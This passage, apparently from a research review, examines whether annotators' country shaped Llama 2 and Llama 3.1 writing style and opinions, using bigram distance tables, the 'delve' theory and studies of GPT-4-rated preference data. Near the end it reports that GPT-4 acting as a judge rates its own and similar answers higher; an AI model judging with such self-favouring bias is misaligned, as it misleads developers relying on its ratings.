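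Chooi generated text with the base and chat versions of each model and counted bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring words. He compared these counts with those in about 400,000 words of written Nigerian English and several million words of American English. The measure is

D = JSD(model, US) − JSD(model, Nigeria),

where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon distance. A higher D means that the model is closer to Nigerian English relative to American English.

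| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from American English | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models had the same D, so a difference in pretraining is an unlikely explanation. Post-training raised D by 0.0033 in Llama 2 and lowered it by 0.0016 in Llama 3.1. But Llama 2 moved away from both American and Nigerian English, and it became more Nigerian only in the sense that it moved less far from Nigerian English.

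The word pairs behind the difference suggest that Llama 2's chat version was more formal. It favoured "it is" and "is not", while Llama 3.1's favoured "it's a" and "it's not". Chooi connects this with the formal English taught in Nigerian schools. However, the Nigerian and American texts may also differ in subject and genre. The American list includes "I was" and "and then", which are common in stories, so the measure may partly separate formal prose from storytelling.

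The study also examined the popular theory that Nigerian annotators taught chatbots to say "delve". Pairs containing the word appeared 7 times in the Llama 2 chat text and 12 times in a slightly larger sample from Llama 3.1. These counts are too small to support a conclusion, and the higher count came from Llama 3.1, which supposedly had no Nigerian annotators.

There is no direct record that Nigerians rated Llama 2's answers. Chooi infers that they did because Meta very probably used Scale AI. Meta could also have reused older ratings for Llama 3.1. The two models differ in size and probably in their supervised fine-tuning examples, and Kenyan and Pakistani annotators lost access at the same time as Nigerians. Any of these could account for differences of a few thousandths.

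Even if Nigerian annotators did change Llama 2's style, they don't appear to have brought its opinions closer to Nigeria's. In Ryan and colleagues' test, post-training left a smaller version of Llama 2 closer to American than to Nigerian opinion. Style may pass to a model more easily than values because almost every answer involves choices of style, such as whether to write "it is" or "it's", while few answers take a position on a moral question such as divorce.

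None of these studies changed only the annotators' country and then measured the finished model's values. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) probably comes closest. It used DPO to train a separate model on ratings from each of several demographic groups, but it scored the models on toxicity and emotional awareness, not on agreement with survey respondents.

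Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset would be a good starting point for the missing experiment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries as their survey, and it includes deliberately varied answers. Researchers could train one copy of a model on Indian ratings and another on American ratings of the same answers, then compare each copy's responses with survey results from both countries.

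### Ratings by AI

Some preference datasets, such as UltraFeedback and Nectar, contain ratings from GPT-4 instead of people, as Wang and colleagues note. The location of human annotators therefore can't directly explain what models learned from those ratings. Ryan and colleagues found that chat models tuned on GPT-4's ratings still moved towards American opinion. The Starling reward model, trained on the same kind of ratings, ranked countries much as Americans do.

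Human annotators could still have had an indirect effect, because OpenAI used human ratings to tune GPT-4. But GPT-4's judgements also depend on its pretraining, its fine-tuning examples and the instructions it receives as a judge. Wang and colleagues add that GPT-4 tends to give higher ratings to its own answers and those of models trained to answer like it. If GPT-4's answers have a Western default, these higher ratings could pass the default on to other models, wherever GPT-4's annotators lived. Developers who use such ratings would need to change the judging model, its instructions or the answers it compares.
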